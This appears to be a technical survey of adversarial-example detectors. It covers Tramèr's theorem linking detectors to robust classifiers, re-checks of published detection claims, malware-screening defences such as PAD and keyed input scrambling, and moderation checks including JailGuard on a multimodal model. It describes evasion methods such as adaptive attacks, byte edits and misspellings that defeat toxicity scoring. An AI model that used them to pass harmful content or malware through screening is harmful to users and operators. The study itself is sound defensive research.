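His theorem is that a detector with robust risk $\beta$ at distance $\varepsilon$ can be turned into an ordinary classifier with robust risk at most $\beta$ at distance $\varepsilon/2$. The new classifier handles an input $\hat x$ as follows:

1. Run the detector's system on $\hat x$. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it flags $\hat x$, search all inputs within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that it does not flag, and output the label of that one.
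3. If it flags all of them, output a random label.

Suppose inputs are points on a line, with a clean cat at 0 and $\varepsilon = 4$. The system answers "cat" between −1 and 1 and flags everything else up to a distance of 4. Beyond that it may answer "dog". An attacker moves the cat to 2, where the system flags it. The new classifier searches from 0 to 4, finds unflagged points only between 0 and 1, and answers "cat". It can't answer "dog" because every point the system labels "dog" is outside the search range.

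The proof shows that whenever the new classifier fails on a clean input, the original system also fails on that input. Suppose the new classifier gives a wrong label to some $\hat x$ within $\varepsilon/2$ of a clean input $x$. The wrong label came from one of the three steps.

- If it came from step 1, the system itself gave $\hat x$ a wrong label without flagging it, and $\hat x$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$.
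- If it came from step 2, the system gave a wrong label to some unflagged $x'$ within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$. By the triangle inequality,
$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat x) + d(\hat x,x') \le \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon,$$
so $x'$ is an undetected error within the detector's own budget.
- If it came from step 3, the system flags everything within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$. That includes $x$, so it rejects a clean input.

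All three count towards the robust risk with detection, so the classifier's robust risk is at most $\beta$. The classifier copies every label the system gives, so its clean accuracy is at least as good as the system's.

The converse also holds. A classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector that is robust at $\varepsilon$. The detector rejects an input if the classifier gives a different label to any point within $\varepsilon/2$ of it. Suppose the classifier is robust on a clean input $x$. Every point within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$ then gets the correct label, so the detector accepts $x$. The detector also can't accept an altered input $\hat x$ within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ that has a wrong label. If it did, every point within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ would have that wrong label, including the point halfway between $\hat x$ and $x$. But the halfway point is also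 within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$, so its label must be correct. (The argument needs a halfway point to exist, which it does for L2 and L∞.) Because the detector rejects every clean input that has a differently labelled point within $\varepsilon/2$, its guaranteed clean accuracy is only the classifier's *robust* accuracy.

The same factor of two appears in error-correcting codes. Suppose the only valid messages are 000 and 111. Changing one or two bits never turns one valid message into the other, so the receiver can detect up to two errors. To correct a message, the receiver picks the nearest valid one, which works only for a single error. In Tramèr's construction, the clean inputs correspond to the valid messages, and the search in step 2 corresponds to the correction.

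Known limits on classifiers therefore carry over to detectors. If no classifier can get below a certain robust risk at distance $\varepsilon$, no detector can get below it at $2\varepsilon$. (Tramèr's text gives $\varepsilon/2$ at this point, but the theorem yields $2\varepsilon$.)

### Checking published detectors

Researchers have tested robust classifiers more thoroughly than detectors, so the theorem can serve as a plausibility check. One can calculate the robust accuracy implied by a detector's results at distance $\varepsilon$ and compare it with that of the best classifier at $\varepsilon/2$. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors, and the results for 12 of them implied a classifier more robust than any then known.

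The table gives seven rows from his comparison. Besides detectors from earlier sections, it includes an attribution detector by Jha and colleagues (2019), the Mahalanobis detector by Lee and colleagues (2018), and NIC by Ma and Liu (2019). NIC is unrelated to LID, although both have an author named Ma.

| Detector | Dataset | Detector's budget | Implied accuracy at half the budget | Best classifier at half the budget |
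|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST | L2, 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Attribution (Jha) | ImageNet | L∞, 2/255 | at least 30% | 55% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Noise and logits (Roth) | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Noise (Yu) | ImageNet | L∞, 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| NIC | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |

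The LID row would have been a good warning in 2018, before anyone had evaded the detector. Passing the check is much weaker evidence than failing it. The claims for Jha's and Roth's detectors are the only two that imply nothing extraordinary, yet later attacks exposed flaws in Roth's.

Adaptive testing by a detector's designers does not guarantee that their robustness estimates are accurate. Raghuram and colleagues ran adaptive attacks, and their CIFAR-10 results imply at least 56% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 2, whereas the best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%.

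### The same comparison in 2026

Robust classifiers have improved since then, so some of these claims should be rechecked. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compiled results for 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, the newest from 2024. The most robust model on CIFAR-10 classifies 75.3% of images correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255. The best figure on ImageNet is 62.1% at 4/255.

For feature squeezing, the relevant distance is an L2 change of 0.5 on ImageNet. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) reports a classifier with 76.3% clean accuracy and 56.3% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 2, four times as far, even though it was trained only against L∞ attacks. Its robust accuracy at 0.5 must lie between 56.3% and 76.3%, so an implied robust accuracy of 67% no longer looks like a breakthrough.

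The 67% may also be too high. Xu and colleagues' overall rates on ImageNet were 85.9% detection and 8.3% false positives. With these rates, Tramèr's calculation gives 67% only if the clean error is about 11%. According to Bunzel, the best ordinary ImageNet classifier of 2018 had an error of 19%, which would lower the implied accuracy to 58%. Tramèr may have used the detection rates for particular attacks, or counted a prediction as correct if the right label was among the top five.

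The answer differs for other detectors:

| Detector | Distance after halving | Implied accuracy | Best in the original table | What newer classifiers achieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing, ImageNet | L2, 0.5 | at least 67% | 54% | 56% to 76% for one 2023 model |
| NIC, ImageNet | L∞, 1/255 | at least 68% | 55% | at least 68.6% |
| NIC, CIFAR-10 | L∞, 2/255 | at least 96% | 85% | at most 95.2% |
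| Mahalanobis distance, CIFAR-10 | L∞, 10/255 | at least 81% | 59% | at most 75.3% |

Singh and colleagues measured the 68.6% at 2/255, so the same model does at least as well at 1/255. The 95.2% is the highest *clean* accuracy of any CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's L∞ list, and robust accuracy can't be higher than that. The 75.3% is the best result at 8/255, and a larger budget can't raise it. So the ImageNet claims are now ordinary, but the two CIFAR-10 claims still imply robust accuracy that none of the listed classifiers reaches.

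### How far the argument reaches

One objection is that the constructed classifier is too slow to be practical, because step 2 searches a region with thousands of dimensions for an unflagged input, which is intractable for a deep network. Perhaps slow classifiers can be far more robust than fast ones, in which case the claims made for the detectors would be unsurprising.

Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to use extra computing time in this way. The bottleneck seems to be data. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but accuracy is lower on new ones. The classifier built from the detector needs no more training data than the detector did, and it uses the extra computing time only when making a prediction. This argument rests on current knowledge, and Tramèr accepts that the question is open. It gives reason to doubt a strong claim about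 a detector, but refuting the claim still requires an attack.

The theorem also concerns the worst permitted input. It doesn't apply to a detector meant only for attackers who don't know about it, or who can submit just a few inputs. The detection rates in the 12 implausible papers may be quite accurate for the attacks tested, but it would be a mistake to expect the same rates against an attacker who can choose any permitted change.

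The proof also requires a true distance, which must satisfy the triangle inequality. Researchers usually measure an adversarial patch by the number of adjoining pixels it covers. This measure doesn't satisfy the inequality, so the theorem as stated does not apply to patches.

The best support for the factor of two comes from certified systems, which have a mathematical proof for each certified input that no permitted change can cause an undetected error. Their figures don't depend on anyone's skill at attacking. Tramèr compared a certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues (2020) with a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021), both on CIFAR-10:

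| Classifier's budget | Certified classifier | Detector's budget | Certified detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 39% | 8/255 | 37% |
| 8/255 | 33% | 16/255 | 32% |

The detector tolerates twice the change at nearly the same accuracy, as the theorem would suggest. Tramèr cautions that the theorem is less meaningful here because unlimited time does help with certification, since one could certify any robust classifier by checking every point within the budget. A figure of 37% is also far too low for most uses.

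### Training the detector on adaptive attacks

If adversarial training works for classifiers, it is natural to try it on detectors too. Vashagh and Razavi-Far start their verifier as a copy of the classifier. Throughout training, they generate images that fool the classifier and also make the current verifier miss the correct label, and they train the verifier to recover that label.

The verifier's resistance to adaptive attacks comes almost entirely from this training. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, leaving it out lowered the AUC under adaptive PGD from 0.82 to 0.01. Four conventional scores, including the top probability and a simplified Mahalanobis distance, were also attacked directly. None had an AUC above 0.03 on CIFAR-10, and at least 98% of the adversarial examples got past each of them, compared with 57% for the full verifier.

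The verifier did about equally well against two L∞ attacks that it had not trained on, with 57% to 58% getting past. This is encouraging, although one of them ends with the same kind of detector-aware PGD used in training. The CW-style L2 attack, which uses a different distance measure, did far more damage on CIFAR-10, where it nearly always got past the verifier. It also got past 95% of the time on SVHN, but only 38% of the time on STL-10. Image size may explain the exception. The attack's L2 budget of 3.0 was well beyond any change the verifier had trained on with the small images of CIFAR-10 and SVHN. But STL-10 photographs are originally 96 × 96 pixels, and at that size the L∞ training budget allows an L2 change of up to 5.2.

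Vashagh and Razavi-Far steer the training examples so that their internal activations resemble those of the target class, but this seems to hurt detection. Without the steering, the verifier's AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.83 instead of 0.79, though its accuracy on clean images was lower.

These results easily pass Tramèr's check. A clean error of 7%, a false positive rate of 5.6% and a miss rate of 57% give a robust accuracy with detection of at least 30% at 8/255, and the true figure is probably below about 40%. Bunzel's most robust CIFAR-10 classifier reaches 75% at 8/255 without a detector, and its clean accuracy of 93.6% is slightly higher than that of the classifier the verifier protects. It is a much larger network, so the comparison isn't a fair test of the two methods, but an operator who can run a network that large would still be better off with the robust classifier.

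Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, report far better results for a similar idea called RADAR. They train a separate network to tell clean images from attacked ones, then retrain it on examples from orthogonal PGD, the adaptive attack that Yun and colleagues also used. The L∞ budget is 16/255. Before the retraining, the detectors had an AUC of 1.00 against static PGD, but close to 0 against adaptive attacks in nearly every case. Afterwards, the average AUC against adaptive attacks was 0.98 or 0.99 on CIFAR-10, SVHN and 50 classes of ImageNet. At a false positive rate of 5%, at most 6% of adaptive attacks succeeded against any detector.

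There are good reasons to doubt that the detectors are this robust. For one CIFAR-10 network, the clean error is 6%, the false positive rate 5% and the reported attack success 0%, so the system would have a robust accuracy of at least 89%. By Tramèr's theorem, that implies that a classifier with 89% robust accuracy at 8/255 exists, but the best classifier in Bunzel's list has 75%.

The attacks also show one of the five signs, because a larger budget generally made them less successful. Lapid and colleagues took this to mean that larger changes are easier to detect, but an attacker with a large budget can still make a small change. The attacks' success rate reached 17% at some smaller budget on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, so the true success rate against that detector at 16/255 is at least 17%, although the attacks achieved only 6% at that budget.

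The attacker's loss, which should fall towards zero as an attack succeeds, levelled off after a few steps at a much higher value than before the retraining. Lapid and colleagues see this as resilience, but the loss would also level off if the attacker's search had got stuck. They describe PGD steps of 0.03, nearly half the budget, and steps that coarse could contribute to a stuck search. Repeating the attacks with smaller steps, and under an L2 budget, would test RADAR better than measuring its AUC again under the same attack.

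## Screening files for malware

In malware screening, the classifier separates malicious files from benign ones, and the detector looks for malicious files that someone has altered to pass as benign. Researchers designed most of the detectors described so far to work on photographs, and some of the reasoning behind them does not apply to malware screening.

### What an altered file has to do

An altered malicious file has to keep working, but it need not resemble the original. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, point out that a change of 100 bytes is not necessarily more obvious than a change of ten. The number of changes measures how hard the attack was, but a file with many changes is no less malicious. So there is no natural budget $\varepsilon$ for the number of changes, and an operator who knows the robust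 risk for ten changes still knows little about the risk from an attacker who makes fifty.

The changes are also discrete. An app either asks for access to the camera or doesn't, whereas a pixel can be made slightly brighter. Some changes would also break the program. For example, an attacker can usually add a permission to an Android app, but may not be able to remove one that the malicious code needs. Features that are hard to change are therefore valuable to the defender.

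An attacker needs only one altered file to get through. If a detector catches 95% of altered files and its misses are independent, an attacker who submits 14 versions has about an even chance of getting at least one past it.

### Raw bytes and extracted features

Some classifiers read a file's raw bytes in order. Others first parse the file and record selected facts, such as the permissions an app requests, the system functions it calls or the sizes of its sections. A common format for Android apps is a list of 10,000 yes-or-no features, each indicating whether the app contains a particular item. The widely used EMBER datasets describe Windows programs with counts and statistics, including how often each byte value occurs.

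The choice between raw bytes and extracted features determines what an attacker can influence. A raw-byte classifier reads comments, padding and leftover metadata along with the code, but feature extraction can discard this extra material. *PAD* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2023) leaves out package names and other items that are easy to rename or inject.

Extracted features also complicate testing. Many researchers attack the list of features instead of the file, because gradients don't pass through the parser. But some altered lists correspond to no working program, and editing a file to change one feature often changes others. A success rate measured on feature lists may therefore overstate what an attacker could do with actual files.

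### LID when distances are tied

If two apps differ in 12 yes-or-no features, their L2 distance is √12. Distances can therefore take only a few values, and many neighbours will be tied. The LID estimator diverges when all $k$ distances are equal, and it also behaves badly close to that point. These are the estimates for $k = 20$:

| Features in which the 20 neighbours differ | LID estimate |
|---|---|
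| 12 for all of them | Infinite |
| 11 for one, 12 for the rest | 460 |
| 10 for one, 12 for the rest | 219 |
| 0 for one, 12 for the rest | 0 |

The estimate halves between the second row and the third because one more feature in one neighbour matches. The last row describes an app whose feature list also occurs in the reference set, which is common because malware authors release many near-copies. Adding a little random noise to break the ties doesn't help much, because the estimate then depends mostly on the amount of noise. If all the distances are equal, noise of up to 1% gives an estimate of roughly 200, and noise of up to 0.1% gives roughly 2,000.

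The problem arises mainly at the input. Ma and colleagues also measure LID in the network's hidden layers, where activations vary continuously and ties are rare unless two files have identical features. *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022) applies the same estimator to recordings of brain activity, which are already continuous. But no published study appears to have tested a LID detector on malware.

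The closest evidence on LID comes from other detectors that use activations. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, tested two of these on Android apps, with thresholds that flagged 5% of validation files. Against a static attack that typically changed only four features, kernel density in the second-to-last layer caught 8% of the altered apps, and a network that used activations from all the fully connected layers caught 6%. Li and colleagues explain that kernel density catches large changes and misses small ones. LID may well have the same weakness, since its estimate depends on the size of the change relative to the distances between neighbours.

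### What an explanation reveals about a file

Analysts use attributions to decide whether an alarm is worth pursuing, to justify a quarantine, and to check that a classifier relies on malicious behaviour rather than a quirk of the training data. In *The Road Less Traveled*, Brosolo, P and Conti (2025) turned Windows malware into greyscale images and trained a network to recognise 15 families. Packing the files or rewriting their code lowered accuracy by up to 50%. The researchers compared attribution maps from SHAP and two other methods before and after these changes. Where the methods marked the same region as important, an analyst could inspect that part of the file and perhaps write a signature for it.

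Attributions can also help reconstruct an attack. *PhilaeX* (2022) counts an explanation of an altered Android app as good if it gives positive scores to enough of the features the attack switched on. As the required share rose from 0% to 90%, the number of good explanations fell more slowly for PhilaeX's method than for SHAP. *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* (2021) similarly correlates the changes made before an attack with the explanation afterwards. Both comparisons require knowing what the attacker changed, which an operator who receives an unknown file doesn't know. Neither method is therefore a detector, and neither gives a false positive rate for flagging new files.

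SHAP has a further problem with files, because their features depend on one another. For example, packing a program changes its byte counts, entropy (a measure of how random the bytes look) and readable strings at once. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026) examines the two usual ways of handling a feature that SHAP treats as missing.

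Interventional SHAP fills in missing features with values from other files. This can pair one program's byte counts with another's entropy, a combination no real file would have. The classifier was not trained on such combinations, so the attribution partly reflects its arbitrary behaviour on them.

Conditional SHAP avoids this by averaging only over files that match the known features, but it then gives credit to features the classifier never uses. Suppose the classifier's score $g(B)$ depends only on entropy $B$, and the file also has some related feature $R$ with the value $r$. The credit for $R$ is

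$$\phi_R = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[g(B) \mid R = r] - \mathbb{E}[g(B)]\big).$$

If the average score is 0.5 overall and 0.7 among files with $R = r$, the unused feature $R$ gets a conditional SHAP value of +0.1. If the next year's files average 0.3 when $R = r$, it gets −0.1, although neither the file nor the classifier has changed. Exact copies of a feature split the credit equally, so adding one copy of a feature with a value of 0.4 reduces its value to 0.2. A detector trained on conditional SHAP values would therefore need recalibrating whenever the mix of files changes.

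When Mohseni and colleagues duplicated 20 features in EMBER-2018, the originals lost 49.5% of their credit in one type of tree-based classifier, almost exactly the predicted half. But the paper describes how the trees divide their splits among the copies, which suggests that the classifiers were retrained with the copies included. Some of the credit may have moved because the new trees used the copies. The result still shows that the explanation depends on how the engineer lays out the features, but it is weaker evidence about SHAP itself.

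*Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) describes the worst case for an analyst, in which the altered file evades detection and a manipulated explanation hides the problem. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Malware Analysis* (2024) reports that accurate explanations can also help attackers. A screening service therefore shouldn't show explanations to whoever submitted the file.

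### Which changes are harmless to a program?

Feature squeezing relies on a slightly darker pixel meaning almost the same thing, but a small change to a byte can reverse its meaning. On common PC processors, the byte 116 can mean "jump if equal" and 117 "jump if not equal", so removing the last bit merges two opposite instructions. Smoothing neighbouring bytes would mix an instruction with the data it acts on. Yes-or-no features already have only one bit, so they can't be rounded further, and their order is arbitrary, so smoothing neighbouring features would be meaningless.

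Rounding makes sense for numerical features such as file size or entropy. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (Kozák and Jureček, 2025) lists lower feature precision among the possible defences. However, Li and colleagues note that later attacks have broken most of the early defences for malware classifiers, including ones that transform the input.

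A better method for files is to normalise the parts that don't affect what the program does. For example, a Windows program begins with a small leftover MS-DOS program that usually just prints an error message, and it may have unused space between its sections. A normaliser could blank these, remove padding and comments, and write the remaining parts in a standard order. The consistency score would be the difference between the classifier's outputs on the original and the normalised copy.

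Normalising can also cause false alarms. Some installers keep their data after the formal end of the program, where it can look like padding, and almost any edit invalidates a digital signature. The normalised copy doesn't have to run, since it is only input for the classifier, but a broken signature may change the output sharply if the classifier has learned to associate signatures with safe files. The threshold must therefore be set using non-adversarial files that have gone through the same normaliser.

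Squeezing a photograph lowers the classifier's accuracy, so the original prediction is worth keeping. But if a region of a file has no function, an operator could classify only the normalised copy. The classifier would lose little by never seeing that region, and the attacker could no longer use it to change the prediction. Comparing the two outputs would then be useful mainly as a warning that someone has tried to evade detection. If the classifier uses extracted features that already ignore such regions, the two outputs are identical and the score is always zero.

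Jafari and Shameli-Sendi describe a related method from earlier work that compares classifiers instead of copies, flagging a file when the members of an ensemble disagree. They also describe work that flags files an autoencoder reconstructs badly, but write that such reconstruction-based methods often struggle against adaptive attacks.

### PAD

PAD, by Li and colleagues, is the most thoroughly tested of these systems. It combines a malware classifier with a detector that scores how far an app's features lie from those of ordinary apps, both malicious and benign. When the detector flags an app, a "malicious" label from the classifier stands, but a "benign" label changes to "not sure" and the app goes for further analysis.

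Both parts are trained on adaptive attacks. A common problem with this training is that an attack may get stuck, and training on it then improves the system little. PAD addresses this by making the detector's score convex, so that it curves upwards everywhere like a bowl. The attacker wants a high classifier loss and a low detector score, so the objective is the loss minus a multiple of the score. If the score curves strongly enough, this objective has a single peak, and a search that keeps climbing will approach it.

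Li and colleagues prove a bound on how close the search gets. Let $J$ be the objective, $x$ the starting point, $x'$ the result after $T$ steps and $x^*$ the best possible result. With $d$ features,

$$\frac{J(x^*) - J(x')}{J(x^*) - J(x)} \le e^{-\rho T/d},$$

where $\rho$ is at most 1 and depends on the curvature. For 10,000 features and 100 steps, the right-hand side is at least 0.99, so the theorem guarantees only that the search closes about 1% of the gap. The search may do much better in practice, but the proof doesn't show it. Li and colleagues also found that the objective still curved upwards in some directions on one of their two datasets, so the single-peak condition did not fully hold there.

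The two datasets were Drebin, with 5,560 malicious and 42,333 benign apps, and Malscan, with 11,583 malicious and 11,613 benign apps. PAD handled at least 81% of altered malware correctly under 30 attacks on Drebin and at least 83% under 27 attacks on Malscan. The exception was an attack that imitates benign apps and can choose among several of them. Against altered apps, PAD did better than some commercial scanners and about as well as Microsoft's, but worse than Avira and ESET. The comparison put PAD at a disadvantage because the attacker knew its features but not those of the scanners.

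This robustness raised the false positive rate even before the detector flagged anything. The classifier in PAD classified 2.36% of benign Drebin apps as malicious, compared with 0.45% for an ordinary network. On Malscan, the rates were 8.58% and 2.73%.

### The 2025 re-evaluation

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi retested PAD and several alternatives on Malscan, using a new attack designed for yes-or-no features and up to 10,000 steps per app. They treated every flagged app as malicious. The last four columns give the share of malicious apps that got through:

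| System | False positive rate | Static attack | Adaptive, up to 10 changes | Adaptive, up to 50 | Adaptive, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 3.1% | – | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| With kernel density | 5.5% | 92% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| With PAD's type of detector, no adversarial training | 10.6% | 98% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial training, no detector | 9.6% | – | 23% | 65% | 97% |
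| PAD | 10.4% | 3% | 36% | 90% | 95% |

PAD caught nearly 97% of static examples but only about 5% of adaptive ones when attackers could make unlimited changes. Li and colleagues had reported that at most 17% of malicious apps got through under the gradient-based attacks they tried. Much of the difference comes from the choice of attack. In the same study, a CW attack converted to yes-or-no features got only 37% past PAD, so an evaluation that relied on it would have made PAD look far more robust.

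In the third row, the convex detector on its own raised the false positive rate by 7.5 percentage points but caught only 2% of the static examples, so it flagged benign apps more often than altered malicious ones. One reason for the high false positive rate is that the threshold was set to flag 5% of all validation apps, about half of which were malicious. Setting it on benign apps alone would have kept the detector's own false alarms close to 5%.

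Adversarial training without a detector let fewer apps through than PAD at both 10 and 50 changes, and had a slightly lower false positive rate. PAD did better only when the attacker could make any number of changes, by two percentage points. An operator gets most of the benefit from the training. PAD's detector is more useful against attackers who don't know it exists.

These results are for feature lists, and Jafari and Shameli-Sendi did not build and run every altered app. The true success rates could be lower if some lists don't correspond to a working app, or higher if a better attack exists.

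### NeuroTrace

*NeuroTrace* tests a different kind of detector, which records how information flows through the classifier. It builds a graph in which each strongly active neuron is a node, connected to the neurons it feeds, and each connection carries its learned weight. A second network learns to distinguish the graphs of altered files from those of unaltered ones.

The malware tests used two classifiers, one for EMBER's Windows features and one for records of program behaviour from the Cuckoo sandbox, which runs suspicious files in isolation. The tests used one static attack per classifier and trained the detector on that same attack. The detector's AUC and accuracy were 100% in both cases.

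However, the results table gives a detection rate of 0.0 at a 1% false positive rate. This contradicts the reported perfect separation, because a detector that separates the two groups perfectly catches every adversarial input at any false positive rate. The paper attributes the zeros to a ROC curve that becomes degenerate when separation is nearly perfect, so they are probably a calculation error. Perfect separation is also a reason for caution, because an attack on features can easily produce values that no real file has, and a simple range check might then work just as well. The paper doesn't test adaptive attacks or compare the malware results with those of a simpler detector.

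Speed is another obstacle. The paper estimates 5 to 10 milliseconds per file for EMBER, but the measured averages were 24.6 seconds for EMBER and 3.9 seconds for Cuckoo. At the EMBER average, a million files would take about 285 days on one machine. The paper recommends the method for offline audits and investigations, which seems right.

### A secret key in front of the classifier

Nasr and colleagues found that small changes to a file could mislead the classifier that Gmail used to send attachments to the right specialised scanner. Google adopted a defence that scrambles the classifier's input with a secret key rather than detecting adversarial files.

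The classifier reads 1,536 bytes of each file. The defence divides them into 96 blocks of 16 bytes and passes each block through one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses at least ten rounds. Google's private classifier learns from the scrambled bytes. It can do so because the same block always produces the same output, so patterns such as a standard file header remain recognisable. An attacker can still train a substitute on the public design, but without the key, the substitute's weak points no longer match those of the private classifier.

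In tests, an attacker with 512 substitute models needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file. More rounds of scrambling would hide the input better, but they lowered accuracy considerably. Adversarial training was less attractive because it reduced accuracy on unaltered files from 99% to 97% when it covered 10-byte changes, and to below 90% when it covered 15-byte changes.

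The defence depends on keeping the key secret. Nasr and colleagues state that an attacker could still defeat it with full access to the system or by testing a very large number of files against it. A key is easy to replace, unlike a secret design, but replacing it means retraining the classifier.

### New honest software also looks unusual

All of these detectors learn what ordinary files look like from existing files. When developers adopt a new compiler or start using a new system function, their legitimate programs become less like the files in the calibration set. Distances to the stored neighbours grow, SHAP values shift, and the classifier's predictions on unfamiliar code may become less stable under harmless changes. With a fixed threshold, false alarms therefore tend to rise over time, even without attacks.

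Malware also changes over time, which can make a classifier less accurate. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (Alharbi and Syed, 2026) cites a study in which an Android classifier trained on one year of data fell from an F1 score of 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are real. Drift is not always so fast, and EMBER2024's creators suggest that their features resist small changes over time.

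The published false positive rates for PAD don't account for most of this. Both studies randomly split the Malscan apps, which date from 2011 to 2018, so the training data included apps from the same years as the test data, which a real scanner never has. A fairer test would train the detector on older files and evaluate it on newer ones. Alharbi and Syed plan to do this with EMBER2024, using 52 weeks for training and the next 12 for testing. They also plan to run a random split to measure how much the usual method inflates the results. Their paper describes the design and test plan but has no results yet.

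Alharbi and Syed's design ranks each week's files by the probability that they are malicious and adds two kinds of warning. The first compares the classifier's score for a file with the scores of a calibration set and flags the file if its score is unusual for its predicted class. The second compares the week's distribution of features or scores with that of an earlier period. Together, the warnings could help distinguish drift from an attack, because a few altered files among 45,000 would hardly change a weekly distribution, whereas a new compiler might change it noticeably. But Alharbi and Syed do not test deliberate manipulation, and an attacker's file could be mistaken for another unfamiliar program in a week of drift.

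The design also checks each explanation by translating its most important features into entries in public catalogues of malware techniques and comparing these with the techniques already recorded for the file. If the explanation points to three techniques, the record lists four, and two appear in both, the agreement is 2 × 2/(3 + 4), or 0.57. Alharbi and Syed regard high agreement as a sign that the explanation is plausible, not that the verdict is correct.

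Malware screening covers so many files that even a moderate false positive rate produces many false alarms. EMBER2024 has 45,000 Windows files per week, and Alharbi and Syed use one malicious file per 55 benign ones as a realistic ratio. If PAD's false positive rate of 10.4% applied to a stream with that volume and ratio, analysts would face about 4,600 false alarms a week and fewer than 800 real ones.

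Recalibrating on recent software helps only if the new files are trustworthy. Kozák and Jureček show that an attacker can alter benign files so that a classifier flags them, which damages trust in the scanner and may block a legitimate supplier. When they added altered files to the training data, the benign ones harmed the classifier more than the malicious ones. Calibrating on software obtained directly from known publishers is therefore safer than calibrating on files the scanner recently passed.

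## Screening images, text and prompts

A screening system decides whether a post, a picture or a prompt breaks a rule. Some systems use a classifier trained for one kind of harm, such as a toxicity scorer for comments, and others use a general-purpose model that covers many rules. An adversarial example here is rule-breaking content that someone has altered so that the system passes it. The alteration has to leave the content recognisable enough to do harm, so an altered insult must still be readable.

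### Why flagged content goes to a person

A moderator can usually judge an altered picture or comment in seconds, whereas an analyst may need hours to work out what an altered program does. The detector can't make that judgement, because its flag only means that the input behaves unusually, and plenty of people edit pictures or misspell words innocently. A false alarm takes half a minute of a reviewer's time if flagged posts go to review, but it removes an innocent user's post if they are deleted automatically.

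The New York Times planned to run all its comments through Perspective, a toxicity scorer from Google and Jigsaw, and pass the abusive ones to human moderators, according to *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017). *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) reports that Google advises against using the tool for automated moderation because the models make too many errors.

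Moderators can't check every post. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) describes purely manual moderation as costly, slow, hard to apply consistently and harmful to the moderators who view the material. The detector therefore has to select the small share of posts that moderators review.

Chatbot users expect an answer within seconds, so the system has to answer or refuse each prompt at once. A person can only review the log later. A false alarm therefore usually means refusing a legitimate request.

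### Pictures that users have already edited

Feature squeezing flags any large difference between the predictions on a picture and on its altered copies. In moderation, the check can be one-sided, because only pictures that the classifier has passed need a second look. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that picture $x$ breaks a rule, according to the classifier, and let $x_k$ be its altered copies. The consistency score is then

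$$s(x) = \max_k h(x_k) - h(x).$$

Suppose the classifier gives a picture a probability of 0.15, then gives 0.20 for a blurred copy, 0.75 for a resized copy and 0.30 for a recompressed copy. The score is 0.60, the difference between 0.15 and 0.75, and the picture goes to a reviewer.

The main difficulty is that honest users also crop, recompress and filter their pictures, and these edits can change the verdict on a harmless picture. For example, a tightly cropped beach photograph contains a higher proportion of skin than the original. The calibration set should therefore include screenshots, memes and filtered pictures. Even then, no score can reliably separate an honest filter from a deceptive one, since the two may produce the same pixels. But the reviewer only has to decide whether the picture breaks a rule, not why someone edited it.

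Alecci and colleagues found that simple changes to pictures could reverse the classifications made by three established commercial services, and that the services' reliability varied with the type of harm.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *JailGuard*, tested a consistency check on MiniGPT-4, a model that answers questions about pictures. The check makes eight altered copies of a picture, gets the model's answer for each, and flags the picture if the answers differ too much. The test set had 400 attack pictures and 600 ordinary ones. These are the results for four ways of making the copies, with false positive rates worked out from the published precision and recall:

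| Change | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Crop and resize | 72.5% | 18.7% |
| Greyscale | 76.8% | 16.0% |
| Blur | 76.3% | 18.3% |
| Mix of rotation, blur and fewer colour levels | 88.3% | 20.7% |

The mix catches the most attacks but also flags a fifth of the ordinary pictures. These figures are probably optimistic, because Zhang and colleagues chose the mix and the threshold using 70% of their data, then reported results on all of it. The ordinary pictures came from public training sets, so they may also include fewer filtered pictures and screenshots than real uploads do.

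Geometric scores such as GeoDetect's need no altered copies, but an honest edit can also move a picture's representation away from its usual neighbours.

### Text has no small distance

Text has no direct equivalent of making a pixel slightly brighter. Adding one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can replace every word and keep the meaning. The number of changed letters or words is therefore a poor measure of whether two texts mean the same thing.

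Hosseini and colleagues showed both sides of this problem in 2017, using nine abusive phrases from Perspective's demonstration website. Small spelling changes lowered the average toxicity score from 85% to 14%, although a reader could still recognise the insults. Adding "not", which made most of the phrases harmless, lowered the average only to 76%. The system also gave most misspelled and random words a score of 34%, which suggests that it had learned little about unfamiliar words. *Not-in-Perspective* reports no significant improvement since then.

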